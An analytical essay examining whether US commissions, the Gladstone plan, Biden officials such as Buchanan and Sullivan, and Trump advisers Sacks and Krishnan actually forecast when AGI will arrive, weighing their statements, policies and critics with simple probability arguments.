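In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, cited new language models as a reason for caution about prediction. "Forecasting the future of AI is difficult," the commissioners wrote in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, adding that few people would have predicted five years earlier that AI systems would write prose almost indistinguishable from a person's.

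Their summary of progress towards "more general" AI includes no date. They wrote that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities, and that even the most capable systems lacked common-sense reasoning. They expected researchers to spend much of the next decade making systems more robust, generalisable and trustworthy. This places work on generality in the 2020s, but they did not say whether it would succeed.

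The commission could consider general AI, because Congress had given it a definition of AI that included systems "designed to think or act like a human". But the commissioners concentrated on nearer-term problems. The first eight chapters of the *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) cover threats, warfare, intelligence work, technical staff, confidence in AI systems and civil liberties, and none is about AGI.

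A warning that the future is hard to predict can't be proved wrong, and it gives planners no probabilities to use. The commissioners' example is more useful because it gives a reason to doubt confident forecasts of a distant date as well as a near one. If language models could surprise most experts within five years, a forecast that nothing like AGI would appear for twenty years deserved less trust than the White House had given it.

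Press coverage focused on fielding AI quickly, spending, and competition with China, so readers had little reason to mistake the report for an official AGI forecast. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* described the commission as a congressionally mandated committee of business leaders and former officials, and summarized its more than 700 pages as a single message that the government needed to field AI quickly. The Washington Times (2021) led with the report's call to spend billions of dollars or fall behind China.

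Congress later took up part of that agenda in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided the federal support for domestic chipmaking that the commissioners had urged. Lawmakers did not need a view on AGI to support the act.

Schmidt later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private group. In *Artificial Intelligence*, SCSP wrote that AGI "could arrive as soon as 2025-2027". This is an estimate of the earliest arrival, given without a probability, and it represents only SCSP's view.

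### Gladstone passes on the companies' timeline

The Gladstone plan contains the most specific timeline of the four, but that timeline came from the AI companies. Harris and colleagues wrote that all the leading labs had publicly declared an "intent or expectation" of achieving human-level and superhuman AGI by the end of the decade or earlier.

A lab's intention to build AGI by a given date is weaker evidence than its expectation of doing so. A company may aim for 2030 because an ambitious target attracts staff and investors, even if its managers privately think success is unlikely. Harris and colleagues joined the two words, so readers cannot tell which labs had made a forecast. They also defined AGI strictly, as a system that can outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains, including making long-term plans that are likely to work in the real world. The labs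 may not have had that standard in mind.

The sources for the timeline were mostly public. A bibliography lists two posts on OpenAI's website, a statement of Anthropic's views, press reports about Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and an earlier Gladstone survey. Gladstone also spoke to more than 200 people over thirteen months, including officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security experts and contacts at the labs. Those conversations informed the action plan but were not a poll, and the executive summary gives no tally of the participants' views on dates.

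Harris and colleagues gave no date of their own for AGI and called the timescale of the risks "highly uncertain". They proposed interim safeguards for the first one to three years and a legal regime from the fourth year on. That schedule could fit AGI arriving around 2030 but does not depend on it.

Their phrase "AI breakout timelines" refers to the time that someone starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the current best, not to when AGI will arrive. They gave the example of rules that would keep this time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, under worst-case assumptions. A regulator would lengthen the breakout time through measures such as restricting access to chips, and contingency planners would decide how much warning they needed.

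According to a disclaimer on the title page, Gladstone produced the document for the State Department to review, its authors were responsible for the contents, and their views did not reflect those of the department or the US government. TIME reported that the department had commissioned the work in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone had four staff and ran technical briefings on AI for government employees. TIME also pointed out that in parts of the plan, Gladstone urged the government to invest heavily in educating officials, which was the company's own business.

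The press generally called the plan "government-commissioned", which is accurate but can lead readers to mistake it for the government's own report, despite the disclaimer. According to an extract on the news site OODA Loop, TIME wrote that many expected AGI "within the next five years or less" and described AGI as technology that could perform most tasks at or above a human level. Five years from March 2024 is March 2029, somewhat before the end of the decade, and performing "most tasks" is an easier standard than outperforming people in every important domain.

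David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said "certainly there's a lot of hype" but also saw many real threats (Krietzberg, 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). Harris and colleagues had partly anticipated such doubts. They conceded that some of their recommendations might be flawed and asked experts to vet them, but argued that severe and irreversible harms justified a wide margin of safety. This argument for contingency planning would still hold even if the labs' dates proved too early.

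The boldest proposal was a new federal agency with power to license advanced AI development. Congress has not created the agency. The US government was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China when the plan appeared, so the continued controls do not show that officials accepted Gladstone's timeline.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This recommendation came first among the ten that the commission considered most important, out of 32 in its annual report. All 12 members voted to approve the report.

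The commissioners wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give items needed for AI a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders first, so other military programmes might have had to wait.

The commission gave no date or probability for the arrival of AGI. Its definition is also hard to apply. It wrote that AGI is generally defined as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine equal to an ordinary person in every domain would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which comes close to describing superintelligence. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted the definition with "usurp" where the version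 now on the commission's website has "surpass".

In the supporting chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. They cited industry insiders who put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who said two years. Other analysts thought that two Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on some measures by June 2024. The commissioners also described a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

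This evidence supports the idea of a close contest over AI in general, but it does not show that China was trying to build AGI or that anyone was about to succeed. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics replied that nothing in the report's nearly 800 pages supported his claim, and warned that an American crash programme might start the race it was meant to win. There was some evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. The notes to an AGI memo by SCSP (2025) include the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, but the existence of a research institute does not show that China had a national crash programme.

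Critics also found technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to a model named "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". The commission's expertise was in trade and security. These errors are a reason to give its technical forecasts little weight, though they have no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

Two commissioners defended the proposal in an interview with Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken argued that "everyone" seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States needed to get there first. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than China's.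 Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about complacency. He thought it was helpful that Chinese advances had recently been disclosed, after DeepSeek released a strong model, as the new administration was reviewing its export controls.

Kuiken gave no date for AGI, and his argument about surprise is only a partial answer to the critics. It is sensible to prepare for a rival whose progress is hard to see, but the same reasoning would justify a race against any rival in any technology, so it can't replace evidence about what China was doing.

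Several outlets correctly identified the source of the recommendation. The Washington Times (2024) wrote of a "congressionally chartered panel", and MeriTalk of a "congressional advisory body". The Decoder credited the idea to Congress in its headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but began the article by explaining that a commission had made the recommendation. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) added that some experts, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, thought the first AGI could arrive in 2025, a date that a hurried reader could easily have mistaken for the commission's.

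When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still circulating the report to lawmakers and officials, and Congress was busy with the budget. Congress later ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI, a far smaller step than a crash programme.

### Does a call to race imply that AGI is near?

It is natural to assume that nobody would propose a Manhattan Project for something decades away. But the decision depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let *p* be the chance that AGI is achievable during the life of the programme, *V* the value to the country of getting it first, *d* the amount by which the programme raises the chance of being first, and *C* the cost. Ignoring other effects, the programme is worthwhile if *pdV* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

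*p* > *C* / (*dV*).

In an invented example, if the programme costs $200 billion, being first is worth $20 trillion, and the programme raises the chance of being first by 10 percentage points, the threshold probability of AGI is 200 / (0.1 × 20,000), or 10 per cent. Someone who thought AGI "very unlikely" in that period, which intelligence agencies define as 5 to 20 per cent, could still support the race. The threshold would be lower if new data centres and chip factories were useful without AGI.

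Including the danger of racing can reverse the result. Suppose that, if AGI is achievable, a race raises the chance of a catastrophe such as a war or a loss of control by 5 percentage points, and that the catastrophe would cost $60 trillion. The expected harm is then $3 trillion, more than the $2 trillion expected gain from a better chance of being first. On these assumptions, no value of *p* would justify the programme, and the expected loss would grow as *p* rose, so people who are sure that AGI is close should oppose the race most strongly.

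The 2024 reports fit this pattern. Harris and colleagues relayed a timeline that ended by 2030 and proposed controls that would slow AI development, while the Review Commission gave no timeline and proposed speeding development up. A reader who inferred each group's forecast from its policy could easily mix them up.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project does not give a date for AGI either. That project produced a bomb in about three years, but when it began, scientists had already split the atom and had a good idea of how a bomb would work. Kuiken also mentioned the Apollo programme in the Axios interview. President Kennedy set a deadline of the end of the 1960s for Apollo, but the commission set none for AGI. Such a deadline would in any case have been a target that depended on funding, not a prediction of when AGI would arrive without it.

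The recommendation still implies a little about timing. The commissioners must have thought AGI possible and believed that money spent now could affect who built it. Someone certain that it would not arrive before 2080 would have little reason to put AI suppliers ahead of other defence orders in 2025. So the proposal makes most sense if the commissioners gave AGI at least a modest chance of arriving within a couple of decades. It does not show that they thought this likely, or that they agreed on the odds. The text that the 12 commissioners approved contains no statement of likelihood, whereas Sherman Kent's colleagues had at least agreed on a phrase, whatever odds each had in mind.

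## Biden officials who expected AGI within a few years

On 4 March 2025, six weeks after Joe Biden left office, Ben Buchanan told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that AI systems close to AGI would probably arrive within a few years. Buchanan had been Biden's special adviser on AI and, before that, director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff. Klein called the podcast episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming".

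Buchanan defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". He doubted that anything would quite meet that standard within four years, but he expected something like it. He said he did not love the term and preferred to talk about extraordinarily capable systems. He thought these would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029.

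Klein wrote about a more capable system than Buchanan did. His description of the New York Times episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* refers to a system that can "beat humans at almost any cognitive task". People in AI labs, researchers and former White House officials had told him it was a couple of years away. Someone who read the description first could easily think Buchanan had made a bolder forecast than he did.

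Buchanan based his view on trends that anyone could look up. He told Klein it was reasonable to "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology was coming soon. In late 2025 he said more about these trends in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He had become convinced between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and to the computing power and data used to train it. He singled out a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded the AI company Anthropic. By late 2025 the laws had held for five years, and he saw no sign of a slowdown. His newest evidence was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a better way to multiply matrices, a core operation in training AI. He took this as the best sign so far that AI could help build its successors.

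Scaling laws are good evidence that models will keep improving as long as companies keep spending. But forecasters still have to judge how much improvement AGI requires, and two people who accept the same scaling laws can predict dates years apart. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that "just how good AI is going to get and when" was one of the most important questions of the moment.

Buchanan had been more guarded in office. On 9 December 2024, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, brought up AGI while asking him about White House policy. Buchanan talked about general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion", according to CSIS's transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024). He said they had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence".

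The March interview was a personal forecast. Klein's title turned it into something that the government knew, which takes a longer argument:

1. Senior officials expected AGI soon.
2. They had better evidence than the public.
3. Their policies rested on this expectation.
4. The government therefore held the view that AGI was coming soon.

### Sullivan planned for AGI without predicting it

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser for all four years, outranked Buchanan and often talked about AI. In 2022 he assembled officials from several agencies to work through how an AI race with China might turn out. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, the outcomes they considered included trade wars, real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". AGI was one scenario in a planning exercise, and the article does not claim that anyone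 expected it.

Sullivan (2024) gave his fullest account in office in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, a speech at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024. He said he had spent four years asking scientists, entrepreneurs and the heads of AI labs what to expect next. Some thought AI would keep growing exponentially and that dramatic change could come "well within this decade". Others thought progress had reached a plateau or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan did not choose between these views. He called the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented" and said the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond".

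He sounded more alarmed as he prepared to leave office. When a reporter asked on 13 January 2025 about the greatest threat to national security, he passed over China and Russia and named the "breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that he phoned with three days left in the job to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI leads to catastrophe. That is a short timeline for the danger but not necessarily for AGI, because AI could cause a catastrophe well before it reached AGI, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

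In 2025, more than six months after Sullivan left office, podcast host Nathan Labenz asked him how soon he expected powerful AI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*). Sullivan replied that transformative AI within the next couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that governments had to make decisions on that basis. He did not think it was inevitable, or certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because "super smart people" disagreed about how much work remained.

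"Distinct possibility" is no more precise than "serious possibility", the phrase Sherman Kent's colleagues had agreed on. The official's denial that AGI was certain by 2030 is consistent with a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent.

Biden often said, according to Sullivan, that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty. That claim was about technology in general and didn't mention AGI. Buchanan expected something close to AGI soon, while Sullivan, the more senior official, treated early AGI as a possibility to plan for.

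### What officials could see that the public could not

Officials had some privileged access. Sullivan met the leaders of all the companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examine models before their release.

This access was of limited use for forecasting. Testing a finished model before release shows what it can do a few weeks or months before the public finds out, but reveals little about models that are three years away. Meetings with executives might reveal more about plans, but executives may exaggerate because they have products to sell and money to raise.

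Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, argued in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that the industry has an interest in making people think AGI is imminent and had "fooled a lot of people in government who aren't technical experts". Buchanan had studied AI for years before he joined the White House, so this criticism doesn't fit him well. It applies better to an official whose confidence came mainly from briefings by the labs.

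Buchanan's account also counts against the idea of secret knowledge. The research that convinced him was public, and in 2020, before he entered government, he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on the importance of computing power. At CSIS he said that the Pentagon had paid for nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the early internet, and so had understood them better than many officials understood frontier AI. He told ChinaTalk that the intelligence agencies needed a change on the scale of their move into space during the Cold War.

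Klein invited Buchanan partly because Buchanan had no connection to an AI lab. By late 2025, Buchanan was doing some advising for Anthropic and other companies, as he disclosed to ChinaTalk. This is relevant to his later remarks about the pace of progress but does not discredit what he told Klein in March.

Many researchers with the same public evidence disagreed with him. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. However, a researcher could doubt scaling alone and still expect AGI soon by another route.

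Marcus went further and saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. He argued that current systems still lacked abilities he had listed in a 2001 book, such as reliably applying an abstraction to unfamiliar cases. One study had found that a recent OpenAI model still failed at multiplying very long numbers. He was also disappointed by GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released after more than two years of expensive work. But AI agents could do a great deal of software work by late 2026, so GPT-4.5 proved a poor guide to the pace of later progress. Marcus's prediction is still open because three years from the interview is March 2028.

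### Chip controls did not depend on a date for AGI

Marcus wrote that the policies Klein and Buchanan discussed, such as limits on chip exports and heavy investment in infrastructure, "rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is nigh". If he is right, the policies would be evidence that the administration expected AGI soon, regardless of what its officials said in public.

The administration took the most important of these measures on 7 October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions". Officials had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other uses of the chips. Buchanan described the CHIPS and Science Act as a supply-chain policy that someone with no belief in AGI could support. The administration's push for new power plants also had other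 purposes, including electric cars and a revival of manufacturing.

Allen had tested this account at CSIS by asking Buchanan whether frontier AI had been on his mind in 2022. Allen noted that officials must give certain legal reasons for export controls but need not list every reason they had. Buchanan declined to speak for his colleagues, but said he had long been certain that frontier AI was important for national security and that computing power was important for frontier AI. He added that China's military use of American chips was beyond dispute, and "that's kind of all you need".

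AI was one of his motives, and the controls came out several weeks before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI. A small group in the White House had clearly seen how much computing power would matter earlier than most people did, but that doesn't mean they expected AGI by a particular year.

A policy is also weaker evidence that officials expected AGI soon when they had other good reasons to adopt it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials who expected AGI within a few years had a 90 per cent chance of imposing the controls, and officials who did not had a 75 per cent chance. An observer who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the officials expected AGI should then raise that probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55 per cent, on learning of the controls.

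### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), released on the day of Sullivan's speech, would have been an obvious place for the Biden administration to adopt a forecast of AGI. Biden signed it, Buchanan worked on it, and it contained orders for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and most of the cabinet. Officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024) that the policy process behind it had lasted about a year and that the memorandum was meant to keep an edge over rivals while building effective safeguards.

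The public text of the memorandum does not use the term AGI or give a date by which AI might reach any level of ability. It describes rapid progress, which it attributes to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger sets of training data. It says that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that these trends show "little sign of abating". AI "may" therefore continue to become "more powerful and general-purpose", according to the memorandum, which does not estimate how likely this is.

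Elsewhere, the National Security Memorandum on AI says that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own ends. That phrase matches the top of the intelligence agencies' scale for likelihood, though the White House did not have to follow the scale. The memorandum gives no such estimate for how AI will develop.

The orders in the memorandum do not imply a date for AGI either. Most of the deadlines fall within a year, and several agencies must report annually for at least five years. The AI Safety Institute was to test at least two frontier models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. Officials could have written all these orders whether they expected AGI by 2028 or thought progress might slow down but wanted the military to make better use of the systems it could already buy.

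A classified annex covers other topics, including how to counter hostile uses of AI. It could contain a forecast, but its existence is not evidence of one.

The memorandum is the strongest evidence against the last step of Klein's argument. An adviser's expectation becomes the government's view only if someone with authority adopts it. Buchanan helped write the memorandum, which the president signed, but its public text does not include the forecast he gave Klein four months later. The administration also did not use the memorandum to replace the White House's 2016 judgement that human-level AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years.

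### Whether a government that knew would have done more

Readers of LessWrong, a forum long used to debate the risks of advanced AI, discussed the interview in a thread called *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. One commenter argued that the title must be wrong, because a government that took the labs' statements seriously would have moved at once to nationalise or ban the companies. The commenter said that its failure to do so showed that it "hasn't a clue". The same commenter was very sceptical that AGI was near, but thought that everyone should put the chance of superintelligence by 2028 at 10 per cent or more, and that this justified drastic action. Another replied that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know anything complicated.

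The Biden administration restricted chip exports and set up the AI Safety Institute, and Buchanan estimated that it hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to strengthen its AI capacity. But he also described its approach as a "light touch", with no binding regulation and testing that was "100 percent voluntary". These measures are modest for a technology that might do almost any cognitive task within one presidential term, and are more consistent with Sullivan's uncertainty than with knowledge that such a technology was coming.

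Officials who expected AGI soon might still have acted modestly, because the right drastic action was not obvious. Klein complained to Buchanan that conversations about AI began with the claim that the most transformative technology in human history would arrive in two or three years, but became hazy when he asked what to do about it. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who once worked for Klein, raised the same problem in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, published in Understanding AI. He understood Buchanan to think that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, and asked what it would mean for policymakers to take that seriously. Nationalising the labs, for instance, might make AI development safer or might speed up a race with China, so officials who agreed on when AGI would arrive could still disagree about whether to do it.

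The AI Now Institute gives a less charitable explanation, arguing that talk of AGI helps companies attract investment and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI harms people. It cites Klein's episode to support its claim that the Biden and Trump administrations both acted as "chief enabler" of the race to AGI. Consistent with this account, the Biden White House sped up permits for data centres and avoided binding rules, but it also restricted Nvidia's sales over the objections of the company, the leading maker of AI chips. A forecast that suits the industry may still be correct, so the institute's argument is a reason to check officials' evidence but not to expect AGI later.

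Buchanan replied to Klein by asking for "intellectual humility". He thought one could consistently say that the technology was coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Marcus welcomed this as an admission that the timing was uncertain. Klein emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had meant he was uncertain about what to do. Klein's reading fits the words better, since Buchanan said in the same sentence that the technology was coming "pretty soon".

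Buchanan also said that Biden's team had been building a foundation for something that was "not going to arrive during our time in office", and that its successors would have to deal with it as a matter of national security. He said chip controls would buy time and the AI Safety Institute would give the new team a way to manage the technology. He had similarly said at CSIS in December that many of the vital decisions were "still to come", and he predicted far more continuity than change.

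This is a fair reason for not having written detailed rules for systems that did not yet exist, but it is a weaker defence of the foundation, which relied heavily on presidential orders and voluntary agreements. Trump's party platform had already promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, so Buchanan knew that much of the work might not survive. If the administration had been confident that AGI would arrive under its successor, it would have had a strong reason to seek safeguards in law, which a new president could not revoke alone.

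## Trump administration statements on whether AGI is near

Buchanan expected Donald Trump's officials to face systems close to AGI. On 23 July 2025, six months into Trump's second term, the White House published its main statement of AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which does not contain the terms AGI or superintelligence. After OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks later, White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was close in posts on social media.

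### The missing term in the Action Plan

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the plan's introduction with Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. With signatories this senior, the plan could have included an official forecast.

Officials may leave out a term because they doubt the thing will happen, find the term vague, want to avoid an argument, or are writing about a shorter period. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio said their goals were for "near-term execution". Officials listing jobs for agencies to start at once have little reason to discuss a technology expected in 2030, and even less if it is expected in 2050.

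The White House came closest to a forecast when it wrote in the plan that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". That is hard to reconcile with the arrival of machines that can do almost any cognitive task cheaply. But the White House also told the Labor Department to fund retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and to set up a research hub that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels", so the sentence about work looks more like reassurance than a prediction. On security, the White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", for example in cyberattacks and biological weapons. This warning gives a rough date for some dangers, but it doesn't include probabilities or address AGI.

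*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed the omission. It argued that AGI has no clear definition and that the term, though perhaps relevant to industry insiders, does not help a government decide how to develop and deploy AI. Like Marcus, it also argued that talk of imminent AGI benefits the labs commercially, because anxious students and schools bring them more users, data and revenue. Its complaint about definitions is fair, but it is a reason to use a more precise term rather than avoid the subject.

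In *Trump’s New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (2025), James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence. He approved of its focus on competitiveness and thought it might suffice for the models of the day. But he put the chance of machines that outthink their creators and act against their wishes at "likely not zero", and wanted the government to plan for it. In Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, similarly called the plan a "missed opportunity" to discuss the loss of human control. Neither man gave a date for AGI's arrival.

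The best evidence of why the term is missing comes from Dean Ball, who led the drafting at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. On his last day there, in August 2025, he said on the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* that White House staff must stay within what the West Wing has agreed (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). His task had been to find a path through "very complex political constraints".

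He discussed the plan further in June 2026, in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He had expected models with frightening cyber abilities by late 2025 or early 2026, but Washington "wasn't living in that world" when he was writing. So he wrote for officials as they were then, but imagined them rereading the plan once they were "30% more AGI pilled", meaning more convinced that AGI was coming. In hindsight, he would have stated more explicitly that the plan was about general-purpose agents. He had left out most questions of AI governance, partly because few such ideas were acceptable inside the administration and partly because many needed new laws.

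Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. In 2016 the White House called even human-level AI "very unlikely" over the same span. The plan's lack of an AGI forecast therefore doesn't mean that Ball, its main drafter, thought AGI was distant. It also doesn't show that Kratsios, Sacks or Rubio shared his expectations, because he deliberately wrote a text that people with very different timelines could sign.

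The White House told the Pentagon to seek agreements with cloud companies that would give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Ball told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that this referred obliquely to the military commandeering the country's data centres in a crisis, in language dull enough that few people noticed. Such access would be just as useful in a conventional war.

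### What Sacks wrote after GPT-5

Sacks published his post on X on 9 August 2025, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The economist Tyler Cowen, who agreed with the post, reproduced it in full in *David Sacks is correct* (2025) on the blog Marginal Revolution. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote. He was disputing the prediction that the leading AI model would reach AGI, use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".

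Sacks said that the leading models were scoring about the same on benchmarks and that companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. Models were also becoming more specialised, with different strengths in areas such as coding and mathematics. Five big American companies were competing to build the most advanced models, and open-source models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost.

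These observations suggest that a take-off had not yet begun, but they reveal little about when AGI will arrive, since five evenly matched companies could all reach it in 2028. Many people who worry about a take-off expect it to start only once AI can do most AI research by itself. No model could do that in August 2025, so they had no reason to expect one company to be far ahead by then. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Axios added that early leaders can lose to a company that does not yet exist, as the first search engines lost to Google.

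His last argument, which relates more directly to AGI, was that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. People had to supply the context, prompt the models heavily, check the output and repeat. He described AI as "middle-to-middle" and not "end-to-end", borrowing a phrase from the investor Balaji Srinivasan. A system that needs a person at both ends of every job is not doing the full range of cognitive tasks. He concluded that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". That phrase is his only direct comment on whether AGI was coming, and it includes no date or probability.

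Sacks thought vigorous competition was healthy and wanted more American companies to release open-source models. He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control. Fortune (2025) placed him close to Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, in a middle position between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. That fairly describes his economic views, but he did not take a middle position on the danger of a runaway AI.

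### Krishnan calls imminent AGI disproved

Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and promised to write about it separately. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the post in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025) and noted that the only reason Krishnan had given so far was GPT-5.

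Krishnan did not define "imminent". Zvi thought the claim was reasonable if the word meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI had ready. Zvi thought Krishnan was wrong about the several-year periods that matter to policy.

Critics also disputed that GPT-5 was a disappointment. It was a large improvement on GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several models in between, so the public saw many small steps. The commentator Prinz pointed out that the name was a marketing choice. OpenAI could have given it to o3, its previous reasoning model, four months earlier, or saved it for an unreleased system that had just reached gold-medal standard in international mathematics and programming contests. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* likewise faulted OpenAI for not saving the name for a bigger advance. It also replied to Sacks that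 progress was still rapid, citing the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

Ball, the plan's main drafter, also disagreed with the idea of a slowdown. In a remark that Zvi quotes in *GPT-5*, he said models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The White House's senior AI adviser drew the opposite conclusion from the same year of progress.

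A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence from GPT-5 would have to be to support Krishnan's conclusion. Suppose someone gave AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving within three years, and thought a release as modest as GPT-5 was half as likely if AGI was that close as if it was not. After the release, their estimate should fall to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7), or about 18 per cent. For it to fall to 1 per cent, which is nearer to "effectively proven wrong", the release would have to be about 42 times less likely if AGI was close. Most critics placed GPT-5 on the existing trend, so it is hard to see how it could count so heavily against that trend continuing.

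Krishnan's claim of a "distraction" is separate from the question of whether AGI is near, because people can doubt that it is near and still want to prepare for it. Thane Ruthenis, replying to Zvi on LessWrong, was surer than ever that large language models would not lead to AGI, but thought they might transform society within the decade if current trends held. He thought policy should be much the same whether or not they were real general intelligences. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, argued that strategy depends little on whether someone's median date is six years away or fifteen. He argued that plans should change with the chance of something drastic within three years, for example if the odds of fully automated AI research rose from 20 to 50 per cent. To show that preparing for AGI was a distraction, Krishnan therefore needed to show that an early arrival was very improbable,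 not just that the typical forecast was too early.

In September 2025 he described the alternative policy in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), defining the race as a contest over chips, models and applications, in which the aim is for most of the world to use American ones. That race is for market share and does not end when someone builds AGI, whereas the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had wanted a crash programme to get to AGI first. The two aims can conflict over exports. Selling advanced chips abroad helps to spread American technology, but if AGI is close, each chip sold to a rival might also help the rival build it.

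### Whether the two advisers spoke for the administration

Sacks and Krishnan posted on social media that AGI is not imminent. Their posts are personal forecasts, and the plan Sacks had signed less than three weeks earlier does not include that view. Zvi therefore went too far when he wrote that the dismissal of imminent AGI "now seems to be an official White House position".

The posts still carried more weight than the opinions of two private investors, which both men had been before they joined the government. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that a White House staffer is "a representative of the President of the United States" and cannot simply try out political messages. If he is right, the two men's superiors at least found the posts acceptable. But a White House can tolerate an adviser's prediction without adopting it, as the Biden White House did with Buchanan's.

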